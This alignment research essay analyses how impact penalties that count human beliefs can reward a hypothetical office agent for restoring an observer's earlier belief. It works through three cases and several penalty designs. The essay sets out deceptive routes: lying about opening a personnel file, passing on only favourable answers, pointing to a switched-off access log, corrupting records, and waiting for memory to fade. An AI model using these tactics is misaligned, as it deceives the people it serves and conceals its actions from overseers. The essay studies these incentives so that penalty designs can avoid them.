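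The stepwise baseline removes the agent's reason to correct itself, just as it removes the reason to close the door. In an example from Vika, an agent that has sped up towards a pedestrian crossing gains nothing by braking at the red light, because it was already penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerated. Suppose the office agent puts a false figure in a report that Ana will read at four o'clock. It is penalized for her future false belief when it files the report, so it gains nothing by correcting the figure at three o'clock. The inaction baseline would give it a reason to make the correction, because doing so would lower the penalty. It would lie about the personnel file for the same reason.

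### Whether anyone can return to an earlier state of mind

All of these figures assume that the agent can restore Ana's old belief, but one could object that this is never really possible. After the lie, she remembers a conversation about a screenshot and having been mistaken about what she saw, and no amount of persuasion will return her mind to the state it was in that morning. If the baseline is her exact state of mind, its reachability is 0 whatever the agent does. The agent's penalty is then 1 at every step, 20 in total, whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie.

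Something like this happened in the sushi restaurant, where the agent could not restore the starting arrangement even by pushing the dish off the belt. The penalty under unreachability with the starting-state baseline was therefore always at its maximum, so the agent left the dish alone, much as it would have with no penalty. On AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the simulated environment.

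Relative reachability did cause trouble in the same restaurant, because it considers many other states, and the agent could keep some of them reachable by saving the dish. It wouldn't necessarily cause trouble with exact states of mind. If Ana never forgets anything, every state she can be in from now on includes having seen the file. She couldn't have reached any of these states if the agent had done nothing. The states she could have reached in that case are now permanently out of reach, so lying to her can't restore any of them.

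The objection is therefore correct for exact states, but a penalty on exact states would be useless. If the agent says good morning to Ana, she will remember that too, so the agent will incur the maximum penalty for the rest of the day, and nothing worse that it then does to her beliefs will increase the penalty. A designer who wants the penalty to guide the agent has to group similar states together, as Armstrong and Levinstein did with their coarse-grained variables. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that forecasts online sales, which should use broad totals rather than a model of each customer. Krakovna suggests measuring the reachability of sets of states, and she and her colleagues propose using representative states instead of every state. Once "Ana believes that nobody opened the file" is a single state, it includes her state of mind both that morning and after a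 successful lie.

The objection partly holds against penalties with finer groups. Suppose the designer separates "Ana never suspected anything" from "Ana suspected something and dismissed it", and keeps "Ana knows" as a third state. The lie only gets Ana to dismiss her suspicion. Under unreachability, the agent still receives a penalty of 1 at every step, because the first state can no longer be reached.

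Under relative reachability, the agent's penalty is a third, and again the lie doesn't change it. The agent can now get Ana to dismiss her suspicion in five steps, a reachability of 0.59. If it had done nothing, it would have needed six steps, a reachability of 0.53, because it would first have had to open the file in front of her. That state is therefore no less reachable than in the baseline, and the agent doesn't lower its penalty by moving her there. But if a penalty based on distance, like the one in Arbital's example of the pink cars, treats a dismissed suspicion as closer to the baseline than a firm belief, the agent gains by lying even though it can't fully restore Ana's earlier belief.

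Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system might benefit from changing how it represents the world, in which case the designer would no longer control how fine the groups are.

### Conditions

An agent with a reachability penalty gains by deceiving an observer back to an earlier belief when all of the following hold:

- The state includes her belief, and in the baseline she holds the earlier one. With the starting state as the baseline, it doesn't matter who changed her mind. With the inaction baseline, the change has to come from something the agent did.
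- The agent goes on paying after her belief has changed, which rules out the stepwise inaction baseline.
- The groups of states are coarse enough that a successful lie takes her back to the earlier belief, or at least makes states reachable again that the agent had lost.
- There is a discount, or the agent's chance of changing her mind is falling, or the penalty also counts gains in reachability and her new belief is one of them.
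- The agent saves more in penalties than it gives up in task reward. In Ana's case the limit is 7.29 under unreachability, and it is lower when less time remains or the lie may fail.
- No honest way of getting her back to the earlier belief is as quick and as sure as the lie.

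## What honest evidence can and cannot restore

An agent doesn't need to lie to Ana if honest evidence would return her to her earlier belief just as quickly and surely. That depends mostly on whether the earlier belief was correct. Honest evidence will tend to restore it if the agent has misinformed her. But if she has learned something true, the agent has very little chance of honestly persuading her otherwise, and we can calculate how little.

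### What it takes to change Ana's mind

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false:

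new odds = old odds × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

Suppose Ana at first thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1/9) that the agent opened a personnel file this morning. Then she glances at the shared screen and becomes 90% sure (odds of 9). What she saw must have been 81 times as likely if the agent opened the file as if it didn't. To return to 10%, she would need equally strong evidence in the other direction.

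The agent could look for such evidence by asking colleagues who were watching the same screen. If each remembers correctly three times out of four, independently of the others, a confirmation that the file was open multiplies Ana's odds by 3 and a denial divides them by 3. Since 3⁴ = 81, Ana is back at 10% once denials outnumber confirmations by four.

### The 1/81 bound

The agent did open the file, so most colleagues will confirm it. But the agent can choose when to stop asking. It could report every answer truthfully, keep asking until denials happened to be four ahead of confirmations, and then end the inquiry. The chance that denials ever get four ahead is 1 in 81, even if the agent never runs out of colleagues to ask.

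No other honest inquiry does better. To see why, take the odds against the claim, which are now 1/9 and would have to reach 9. A new piece of evidence x multiplies them by P(x | false) / P(x | true). Because the claim is true, x turns up with probability P(x | true), so the average multiplier is

Σ P(x | true) · P(x | false) / P(x | true) = Σ P(x | false) = 1

(The sum is slightly less than 1 if some evidence could turn up only when the claim is false.) So the odds against a true claim never rise on average, whatever the agent looks at next. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the same property for the odds against a true statistical model.

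Now let the agent stop as soon as the odds against the claim reach 9, and let q be the chance that they ever do. The odds can't be negative, so their average when the agent stops is at least 9q. That average can't be more than the 1/9 they started at. Therefore

9q ≤ 1/9, so q ≤ 1/81, or about 1.2%

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that such a quantity ever reaches a given level. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the underlying theorem for any stopping rule that depends only on the evidence so far.

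Smaller changes are easier to undo. The bound on the agent's chance of success is the present odds against the claim divided by the odds against it that the agent needs. If a designer counts Ana as not believing the claim once she is at 50%, the agent's chance is at most 1 in 9. If she had only gone from 40% to 60%, it would be at most 4 in 9. But for a change as large as Ana's, an agent that could use only honest evidence would have almost no chance of restoring her earlier belief, and under unreachability it would receive nearly the maximum penalty.

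### Choosing the evidence without faking it

The agent might hope to do better by designing the inquiry cleverly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study how much someone can gain this way. In their example, a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds, but can choose what to investigate. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

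A Bayesian's expected future belief equals her present one, which limits what honest evidence can restore. If Ana is 90% confident in a claim, she must expect her confidence after any inquiry to average 90%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any spread of future beliefs with that average, some investigation could produce it.

The office agent could copy the prosecutor. It could pick a test that always clears it if it didn't open the file, and clears it one time in 81 if it did. Ana would fall to 10% whenever the test cleared it. She would put the chance of this at

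0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/81 = 1/9

Nine-tenths of that chance comes from the possibility that the agent is innocent. The agent knows it is guilty, so it should expect to succeed only one time in 81. A well-chosen test can reach the bound but not exceed it.

*Posterior Probabilities* (2020) generalises the gap between Ana's 1/9 and the agent's 1/81. Someone who knows the truth always thinks a Bayesian is more likely to end up confident of it than the Bayesian herself does. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the theory of persuasion to people who start with different beliefs, as the agent and Ana do.

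Honest evidence would, on average, make Ana more certain that the agent opened the file. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if a claim is true, a Bayesian's expected belief in it after seeing evidence is never lower than before. In their example, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show five more often than it should. If it is loaded, a single throw will still probably show another number, which would lower her belief to 9.64%, but a five would raise it to 11.76%, and the average is 10.064%. They also derive a limit on how far a Bayesian is likely to be led astray. For Ana, the limit is about 4.6%, which is correct but looser than 1/81.

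These results assume that the observer knows how probable each piece of evidence would be, and that she sees all of it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption that the sender can't distort or conceal the results. An agent that would lower its penalty by returning Ana's belief to 10% has a reason to distort and conceal evidence.

### The routes that remain

The simplest is lying. If the agent invents four colleagues' denials, Ana gives them the weight of real ones and returns to 10%.

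Selective disclosure can work just as well. Suppose the agent asks colleagues privately and passes on only the denials. On average, it will need to ask sixteen colleagues to collect four denials. Each report is true, and if Ana thinks the agent asked only those four people, her belief that it opened the file returns to 10%. Had she heard all sixteen answers, typically twelve confirmations and four denials, she would have been more than 99.99% sure that it opened the file. The tactic works only while she trusts the agent to report every answer. If she knows that it passes on only denials and had plenty of colleagues to ask, she learns very little from four denials.

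An agent can also mislead Ana while reporting everything it finds. Suppose it knows that the access log was switched off this morning. It suggests checking the log, and the log shows nothing. If Ana thinks the log misses only one access in 81, she goes back to 10%. The bound doesn't prevent this because it is an average over all the ways the claim could be true. Most of them would have left an entry in the log, but the agent already knows that this is one of the rare cases that wouldn't.

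An agent could also damage Ana's memory or the records she relies on. She went from 10% to 90% because of what she saw, so if she stops trusting what she saw, she goes back to 10% without needing another story to believe. Harris (2023) argues in *Beyond Belief* that disinformation typically aims to produce false beliefs but sometimes aims only to keep people from believing the truth. One of his examples is the incompatible stories that Russian media published after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down, which seemed intended to confuse audiences. An agent could similarly produce conflicting logs until Ana no longer knew which, if any, to trust.

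The last route, an honest one, is for the agent to reverse the fact itself and say so. If Ana believes that the file is open, the agent can close it and tell her, and she will correctly believe that it is closed. The 1/81 bound doesn't apply, since the claim is no longer true. But she still knows that the file was open earlier, and nothing the agent does now can make that false. An honest report of the reversal can even reveal the earlier fact to someone who didn't know it. If the administrator hadn't noticed that the salary records were exposed, she would learn it from a message saying that they no longer were.

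A designer could base the penalty only on beliefs about the present, so that an honest reversal would remove all of it. But the penalty would then leave out the administrator's belief that the records had been exposed, and she needs to know that to find out who read them.

### Three test cases

A proposal for dealing with belief changes has to handle at least three kinds of situation.

In case A, the agent confuses Ana with another employee and tells her that the finance department rejected her expense claim, when in fact it approved the claim. Her belief that the claim was rejected rises from 10% to 90%. The agent can return her belief to 10% by admitting the mix-up, which removes her reason for the change. If it also shows her the approval, her belief falls well below 10%. A penalty on exact probabilities would punish the agent for leaving her better informed than she was at the start,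 which is another reason to treat "Ana doesn't believe that her claim was rejected" as a single state.

In case B, Ana discovers that the agent did open the personnel file. The agent can restore her earlier belief only by deceiving her, apart from the 1-in-81 chance that honest evidence happens to mislead her.

In case C, the agent leaks something private. Ana's colleagues are planning a surprise party for her, and the agent sends her an invitation by mistake. It could tell her the invitation was for someone else's party. This is also deception, but the colleagues would welcome it, and Ana might too. Cancelling the party wouldn't help, because she would still know one had been planned.

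### Which of these is manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the definitions of manipulation around four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Carroll and colleagues say an incentive exists if a behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the agent's actions, through a person's state of mind, to the agent's reward. A penalty that counts beliefs creates such a path in all three cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that heavily penalizing influence might remove incentives to manipulate people. It may well do so before Ana's mind has changed, but afterwards a penalty measured from her earlier belief rewards the agent for influencing her again.

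A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An agent that plans to restore Ana's belief to lower its penalty has intent in all three cases, including case A, where it tells her the truth only because that is the best way back to the baseline. The same policy would lie to her in case B, so a tester who saw the agent promptly correct its mistakes in situations like case A would have learned little about its honesty.

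Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her beliefs or behaviour. In case A the agent can be completely open. In case B it can't, because Ana would be unlikely to believe the story about the screen if she knew the agent was trying to restore her old belief. In case C the agent has to be covert only until the party, when Ana finds out and can say whether she minded. She might also have said beforehand that she likes surprises. Covertness is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether a system changed their minds can lead them to answer yes. In case B, the question might also make Ana suspicious again.

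Harm is the most disputed of the four. By one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The correction in case A is harmless by this test. The lie in case B might not leave Ana worse off, but it could harm the colleague whose personnel file was involved, who may now never hear what happened. The lie in case C probably leaves Ana better off, though some people think even beneficial manipulation does harm by overriding a person's judgement.

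Another proposal measures harm as a change from a person's initial state. Carroll and colleagues object that people also change without being manipulated, often for the better, for example by following the news. Some researchers instead measure harm against how the person would have changed without the system. Carroll and colleagues reply that this hides a value judgement, since people might have become more polarized without the system. Both proposals use the same baselines as the impact penalties, so under either one the lie in case B would count as repairing harm.

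| | A: mistaken rejection | B: personnel file | C: surprise party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to restore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes, if planned to lower the penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Not needed | Needed indefinitely | Needed until the party |
| Harm | None | At least to the file's owner | Disputed |

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation, but they think it probably requires covertness. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. They also discuss a proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation, which they consider too broad. It would include the correction in case A and software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more.

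*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) defines manipulation as occurring when a belief changes, the speaker intends the change, and the speaker conceals something. The speaker doesn't have to say anything false. This definition suits restoration because it leaves open whether the result is harmful. It counts B and C as manipulation, but not an open correction in A. It also covers the agent that passes on only the denials. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by telling them about real crashes. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

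### Observers who are not Bayesian

The 1/81 bound holds only if people update exactly as the formula requires, which real people don't do. Suppose Ana wants the matter to go away, so she counts every denial twice, dividing her odds by 9 instead of 3, but gives confirmations their proper weight. If the agent asks colleagues one after another and reports every answer, the chance that she ever falls back to 10% or lower rises from 1 in 81 to 26 in 81, or about 32%.

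The agent has then told her nothing false and reported every answer. But if it started the inquiry because it knew how she treats denials, and kept this from her, it has manipulated her under the three-part definition. So requiring the agent to report everything truthfully isn't enough to prevent manipulation of fallible observers.

People can also give evidence too little weight, and psychologists have measured how far corrections fall short. In case A, the agent's admission should cancel the whole factor of 81. If Ana lets it cancel only a factor of 9, she ends up 50% confident that her claim was rejected. The agent may then lower its penalty further by exaggerating to restore her earlier belief, which was correct. For example, it could lie to her that three people in the finance department have personally checked the approval when nobody has.

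The agent could also wait for Ana to forget. If her memory of the screen fades, she may drift back towards her old belief without hearing any new evidence. The agent would still have a reason to avoid reminding her, even if she asked it directly what had happened that morning.

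## Changing the baseline or refusing credit for reversal

The office agent gains by restoring Ana's earlier belief in all three test cases: when she wrongly thinks that finance rejected her expense claim (A), when she rightly thinks that the agent opened a personnel file (B), and when she has found out about her surprise party (C). The exact formula hardly matters. Let p be the probability that Ana gives to the claim in question, and p* the probability she would give it in the baseline. Suppose the agent pays β · f(p) at every step, where f shrinks as p gets closer to p*. If the agent can move her to a closer value p′ by giving up c in task reward, and n steps remain afterwards, it gains whenever

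β · n · (f(p) − f(p′)) > c

Nothing on the left depends on whether p′ is accurate or on how the agent got her there.

Penalizing the agent once instead of at every step doesn't help. Vika mentions a version that applies the penalty only at the start, by comparing a forecast of the agent's whole plan with a forecast of inaction. At that point, a plan that includes a successful lie to Ana already scores better than one that leaves her knowing about the file.

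An undiscounted reachability penalty can avoid the condition, because it gives the agent credit for a lie it could tell, so the agent gains nothing by telling it. Otherwise, if the designer counts beliefs and lets the agent talk to people, the penalty has to depend on something besides Ana's present belief and its distance from her old one. That could be the history of her belief, how the agent changed it, or a different baseline, such as the truth. History is the easiest to add, since the designer only has to record when her belief changed and by how much.

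From here on, distance means the change in probability, so going from 10% to 90% is a distance of 0.8, and β is 1.

### The open door

The stepwise inaction baseline uses one step of history, and the door example from Krakovna and colleagues shows a drawback of this. An agent has to go out to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

When the agent opens the door, the designer's forecast compares two futures in which the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks if the door is open and survives if it is shut. The agent is therefore penalized for the vase at that moment, by the same amount whether or not it closes the door later. At the next step, the agent is outside with the door open, and doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so that outcome has become the default. The agent has no reason to close the door and goes straight to the store.

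On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna put this more strongly and said that the stepwise baseline "would actually penalize closing the door". That depends on the deviation measure. If the designer counts only lost options and uses no discount, closing the door incurs no penalty, because the agent could still reopen it and let the vase break. If the designer also counts gains, the agent is penalized for saving the vase, perhaps as much as it was for endangering it.

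Case A has the same structure. The agent tells Ana that finance rejected her claim and incurs a penalty of 0.8. Her false belief then becomes the default, so leaving her misinformed adds no further penalty. Correcting her would move her 0.8 away from that default and add a second penalty of 0.8, bringing the total to 1.6.

Researchers still choose this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". That is sensible for a robot in a room full of vases, but it also means no penalty for an agent that leaves Ana misinformed. The paper's design penalizes only effects that it estimates to be negative, so it probably wouldn't penalize a correction, but it wouldn't give credit for one either.

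Armstrong, commenting on Vika's post, added that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, so the agent can rank the same outcomes differently at different times. In Vika's example of the pedestrian crossing, a collision is a departure from the default before the agent accelerates, but the default afterwards. Similarly, an agent could plan to misinform Ana briefly and correct her by the afternoon, but by then the penalty would no longer give it any reason to correct her.

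TurnTrout suggested in the same discussion that designers could replace the do-nothing baseline with a simple trained policy that represents what normally happens. If ordinary office assistants correct their mistakes, such a policy would tell Ana that finance had approved her claim, and the agent would be penalized for keeping quiet. But the result depends entirely on the examples the policy learned from. If assistants usually keep quiet about files they shouldn't have opened, keeping quiet becomes the baseline in case B, and the agent is penalized for confessing.

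### Good and bad offsetting

Krakovna changed her mind about whether agents should undo their own effects. In their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues listed offsetting, interference and indifference to how much damage an agent does among the bad incentives an impact penalty can create. They called avoiding these incentives "a bare minimum for an agent to be both safe and useful". They recommended the stepwise baseline because it removed the incentive to offset.

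By July 2020, when she posted as Vika, she saw a trade-off, because the feature that stops an agent from undoing the result of its task also stops it from undoing damage it has set in motion. On AXRP she said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea, but she didn't claim to know which baseline was right.

Her test for bad offsetting is whether the effect is part of the task, and under that test the lie in case B wrongly counts as good. Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting in general as what happens when an agent "covers up its tracks", which is figurative for a door but literally true for the personnel file.

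Krakovna hoped that designers could prevent bad offsetting through the task reward. They would reward the agent for every step in which the task remains done, rather than once for finishing. The agent that warns Ana that her security badge expires on Friday would then receive 1 for every step in which she knows this. Even with a penalty of 0.8 because she wouldn't otherwise know it, the agent would have no reason to talk her out of believing it.

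Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy, and all of them apply to beliefs:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of keeping the work in place. Suppose the security office extends Ana's badge by a month. If the designer defined success as "Ana believes that her badge expires on Friday", the agent now has a reason to keep the news from her.
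- Many tasks have no finished state. An agent that answers questions all day earns its reward bit by bit, and no single belief of Ana's shows that it has succeeded.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also argued that a cure for cancer matters because of what people do with the rest of their lives, and that a designer can't write all of that into a reward. Krakovna agreed that she wasn't sure how feasible her remedy was. The same problem comes up whenever an agent tells someone something useful, because that person will draw conclusions from it and pass it on. A designer can reward the agent for Ana's knowing the expiry date, but would struggle to list everything she and her colleagues might then believe.

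Where designers can't change the reward, Vika proposes restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. The penalty then compares the actual world with one in which the agent stopped right after its last success. This would shorten the period in which the agent gains by lying. Suppose the office agent earns a reward for an expense claim every three steps, and Ana sees the file just after one of these rewards. Leaving her alone incurs a penalty of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, compared with 16 over 20 steps under the ordinary inaction baseline. After the next reward, the baseline includes her knowledge of the file, so a lie would move her beliefs away from the baseline.

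But the restart also protects false beliefs. If the agent misinforms Ana and earns a reward before correcting her, her false belief becomes part of the baseline, and the agent loses 0.8 by correcting her. The length of the period also depends on how often the agent earns a reward. If it earns one once a week, it can benefit from lying for up to a week. Vika adds that the proposal suits only tasks with occasional rewards, and that designers would still need forecasts at each restart to catch delayed effects.

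### Refunds

Designers can also charge for changes in distance from the baseline instead of for the distance itself. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, proposed an impact measure of this family. It rests on a potential, which is a number attached to each state, and the agent's reward depends on how that number changes. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, proved that the total size of a related penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel give the charge at each step as

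γ · dₜ₊₁ − dₜ

where dₜ is the distance from the baseline at step t. Here γ is the agent's discount on future rewards, not the reachability discount. The agent values a charge at step t at γᵗ times its face value, so over T steps the charges add up to

Σ γᵗ (γ · dₜ₊₁ − dₜ) = γᵀ · d_T − d₀

All the intermediate distances cancel out. Since the agent starts at the baseline, d₀ is zero and the total is γᵀ · d_T. In reward shaping, designers add similar differences to help an agent learn faster without changing which policy is best. The best policy stays the same because designers set the potential to zero at the end. An impact penalty instead keeps the final distance, which is the only distance the agent is penalized for overall.

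With γ at 1, the agent receives a penalty of 0.8 when Ana sees the personnel file and no further penalty while she goes on knowing about it. It regains the 0.8 if she comes to believe the agent's lie. This incentive to lie is much smaller than under a penalty on distance at every step, where a lie that takes effect with 15 steps left avoids 15 × 0.8 = 12 in penalties. But the agent is also penalized much less for letting her see the file, and raising β to make up for this would also raise the amount it regains by lying.

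The bigger difference is timing. A penalty on distance at every step gives the agent a reason to lie at once, whereas under a refund it only has to restore Ana's belief before the end. It can therefore wait until she is tired, her memory has faded or a colleague who could contradict it has left. Waiting still doesn't lower the agent's total when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives a credit of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for every step in which Ana still knows about the file, just enough to offset the discounting of its refund, so the total is zero no matter when it restores her belief.

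An agent that never restores Ana's earlier belief can still lower the total penalty by delaying the end of the run. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for Ana's knowledge of the file is 0.65 if the run ends after 20 steps and 0.11 if it ends after 200.

Vamplew and colleagues kept task and impact as separate objectives and tried several ways of ranking them. If a designer ranks impact strictly first, losing task reward no longer limits how much effort the agent will put into a lie.

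Refunds also don't depend on what people do before they are corrected, which is why Naiff and Goel worry most about late reversals. In case A, suppose Ana borrows money because she thinks her claim failed, and the agent corrects her three weeks later. The correction is still worth making, but she has paid interest on the loan, and the agent's total is the same as if it had corrected her within a minute.

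Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and compares the result with doing nothing over the same window. It would get credit for closing the door on its way out, but not for reversing something it did last month. This seems reasonable for objects, since early reversals disturb few plans. For beliefs, the limited window would remove credit only for late lies. The agent on the file server would still get full credit for telling the administrator within minutes that the exposure was a false alarm.

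### Charging for every movement

A designer could instead refuse any refund and charge for the total movement of Ana's belief:

Σ |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

If her belief goes from 10% to 90% and back, the total is 1.6, compared with 0.8 if it stays at 90%. The stepwise baseline is close to this rule because it also penalizes each change once.

Under either rule, the agent incurs a larger penalty for the lie in case B than for leaving Ana alone. It also has no reason to open the file planning to lie afterward, since the lie would double the penalty. It can still avoid the first 0.8 by making sure that she never sees the file. The absolute value matters because, if the designer squared each change instead, the agent would do best by changing her belief gradually. A single jump from 10% to 90% would incur a penalty of 0.64, but eight ten-point steps would incur only 0.08 in total.

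The obvious drawback is that correcting her in case A also costs 0.8. There are less obvious ones.

The charge can still make lying worthwhile when news is about to spread. Suppose Ana is going to tell two colleagues about the file, and each of them will move from 10% to 90%. If the agent is charged for all the movement its actions eventually cause, staying silent will add 1.6 to its charge, while lying to Ana will add only 0.8, so the agent does better by lying. A designer can prevent this by forecasting the spread and charging the full 2.4 when Ana first sees the file, with no refund if she never tells anyone. The forecast then has to be accurate, because an agent that has already been charged for a rumour gains nothing by letting people check it.

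The charge also discourages the agent from sharing the evidence behind its conclusions. Suppose it asks four colleagues whether the file was open, and they alternately say yes and no, each answer changing Ana's odds by a factor of 3. If she hears the answers one at a time, her belief goes from 90% to 96.4% and back, twice, and the total charge is 4 × 0.064 = 0.26. If the agent tells her only that the answers balanced out, she stays at 90% and the charge is zero. She would learn more from the individual answers, for instance that the two denials came from people who had been out of the room.

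The agent also has to guess what Ana believes. If its estimate shifts by five percentage points at each of 20 steps, adding up the changes gives a penalty of 1.0, more than the penalty for letting her find out about the file. The agent could avoid this penalty by checking her beliefs less often. It would be better to penalize only the difference each action makes to the forecast of her belief, although the designer then needs a reliable forecast of what she would believe if the agent did nothing.

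A milder version penalizes only movement away from the old belief. The penalty is 0.8 when Ana's belief moves to 90%, zero when it moves back, and another 0.8 if it moves to 90% again. The agent then neither gains nor loses if Ana's old belief returns.

### Cases A, B and C under each design

The table shows how much restoring Ana's belief lowers or raises the agent's penalty, compared with leaving her alone. It assumes that restoring her belief takes effect with 15 of the 20 steps left, that γ is 1, and that the penalty counts only movement the agent causes. The first two rows use the inaction baseline.

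| Charge | A: correcting the mistake | B: lying about the file | C: hiding the party again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at every step | Saves 12 | Saves 12 | Saves 0.8 per step until the party |
| Change in distance | Saves 0.8 | Saves 0.8 | Saves nothing if the run ends after the party |
| Stepwise baseline | Costs 0.8 | Costs 0.8 | Costs 0.8 |
| Total movement | Costs 0.8 | Costs 0.8 | Costs 0.8 |
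| Movement away only | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Case C differs in the second row because the secret was due to come out on a set date. Ana would have learned about the party when she walked into it, whatever the agent did. From that evening on, her beliefs match the baseline, and the agent recovers its 0.8 without lying to her. Its net penalty for spoiling the surprise is zero, since all the harm lay in the days before. The same applies to more serious secrets. If an agent leaks a company's quarterly results the day before publication, by the end of the week everyone believes what they would have believed anyway, so a penalty on final distance would be zero.

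Cases A and B match in every row. Ana's belief goes from 10% to 90% and back in both, so no penalty based on those numbers alone can be smaller for the correction than for the lie. A designer who has only those numbers might still prefer to penalise only movement away. The agent would then need some other reason to correct its mistakes, such as an instruction, but the penalty wouldn't discourage it from following that instruction, whereas a penalty on total movement would.

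## Judging belief changes by accuracy, by means or by causal path

A designer who wants to treat the correction in case A differently from the lie in case B needs more information than Ana's probabilities. The obvious thing to add is the truth, which is that finance did approve her expense claim and the agent did open the personnel file. The designer could also look at how the agent changed Ana's mind, or stop some of its effects on her from counting towards its reward.

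The figures below use the earlier settings, so there is no discounting and a change to Ana's belief takes effect with 15 of the 20 steps left.

### Measuring belief against the truth

As before, p is the probability that Ana assigns to a claim, but p* is now the probability that accurate information would support. At every step, the agent receives a penalty of |p − p*|.

In case B, p* is 1 because the agent did open the file. The penalty is 0.1 per step while Ana is 90% sure of this, and 0.9 per step if the agent talks her back down to 10%. The lie therefore increases the total penalty by 12, whereas before it reduced it by 12. In case A, p* is 0, so admitting the mistake reduces the penalty by 12. Showing her the approval reduces it slightly more, so the agent is no longer penalized for leaving her better informed than she was at the start.

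This penalty also applies to concealment. Before the agent opens the file, Ana gives a 10% probability to the false claim that it has done so, an error of 0.1. If the agent opens the file in front of her, the claim becomes true and her probability rises to 90%, so her error is still 0.1. If it opens the file unseen, she stays at 10% and her error becomes 0.9, which adds 16 to the penalty over 20 steps. The agent therefore has a reason to tell her. But opening the file in full view adds nothing to the penalty, so the designer needs some other penalty to discourage that.

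Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, compare two measures that differ in just this way. "Deceptive regret" adds up how far each utterance moves the listener's beliefs, much like the charge on total movement. "Belief misalignment" uses the truth:

(1/n) · (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

Here φ lists the true answers to some yes-or-no questions, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's n utterances, and the bars denote the sum of the errors over all the questions. Abdulhai and colleagues introduced the second measure because the first doesn't distinguish informing a listener from misleading her. The second also correlated slightly better with people's ratings of how deceptive a dialogue was (0.79, against 0.74 for the first).

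Belief misalignment would have two flaws as a penalty. First, it adds the errors together, so an agent can offset a lie with unrelated truths. Lying to Ana about the file adds 0.8, but telling her two trivial facts she was undecided about subtracts 0.5 for each, which leaves the agent with a better score than if it had said nothing. Second, it divides by n, so an agent with a bad score can improve it by talking more. A designer could fix both flaws by penalizing each belief separately and not averaging over utterances.

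### Secrets

Accuracy is the wrong standard for case C. There is a party, so hiding it from Ana again adds 0.8 per step to the agent's penalty until the party takes place. The agent would also have had a reason to spoil the surprise, since telling her cuts her error from 0.9 to 0.1. It would have the same reason to disclose salaries and medical records. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, mention an agent that has to change its bank account password and would prefer other agents not to know the new one, but under a plain accuracy penalty that agent would do best to announce it.

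A designer can answer this by charging only for error that the agent adds:

max(e − e₀, 0)

where e is Ana's error now and e₀ is the error she would have if the agent had never acted. Without the agent, there would still be a party and Ana would still think it unlikely, so e₀ is 0.9. The agent pays nothing whether she knows or not, and has no reason either to tell her or to hide the party again after a leak. In case B, without the agent nobody would have opened the file. Ana's 10% would be nearly right, e₀ is 0.1, and the lie still costs 12.

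The rule treats the two lies differently because the agent created the fact in case B but only revealed one in case C. This won't always match what people want. Suppose Ana's manager opened the personnel file and the agent accidentally told her. Her ignorance is then the default, so the agent can lie to her without penalty if the manager asks it to. The rule doesn't penalize leaks either, or true beliefs that lead to harm, which Klassen and colleagues count as epistemic side effects.

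Designers may need to list secrets separately. The automated planner in *Towards Human-Aware AI* accepts weighted preferences about what particular people should believe. One type, "oblivious", is satisfied as long as someone still considers a claim possible, so a designer could specify that Ana should keep thinking there may be no party. But somebody has to list each secret before the agent comes across it.

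### Who supplies the truth

The most serious objection to an accuracy penalty is that it needs a source of truth. Abdulhai and colleagues wrote the true answers into their dialogues, but nobody has a list of true answers for an office. In one of the dialogues, a seller describes a house whose features the researchers have fixed, and a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature.

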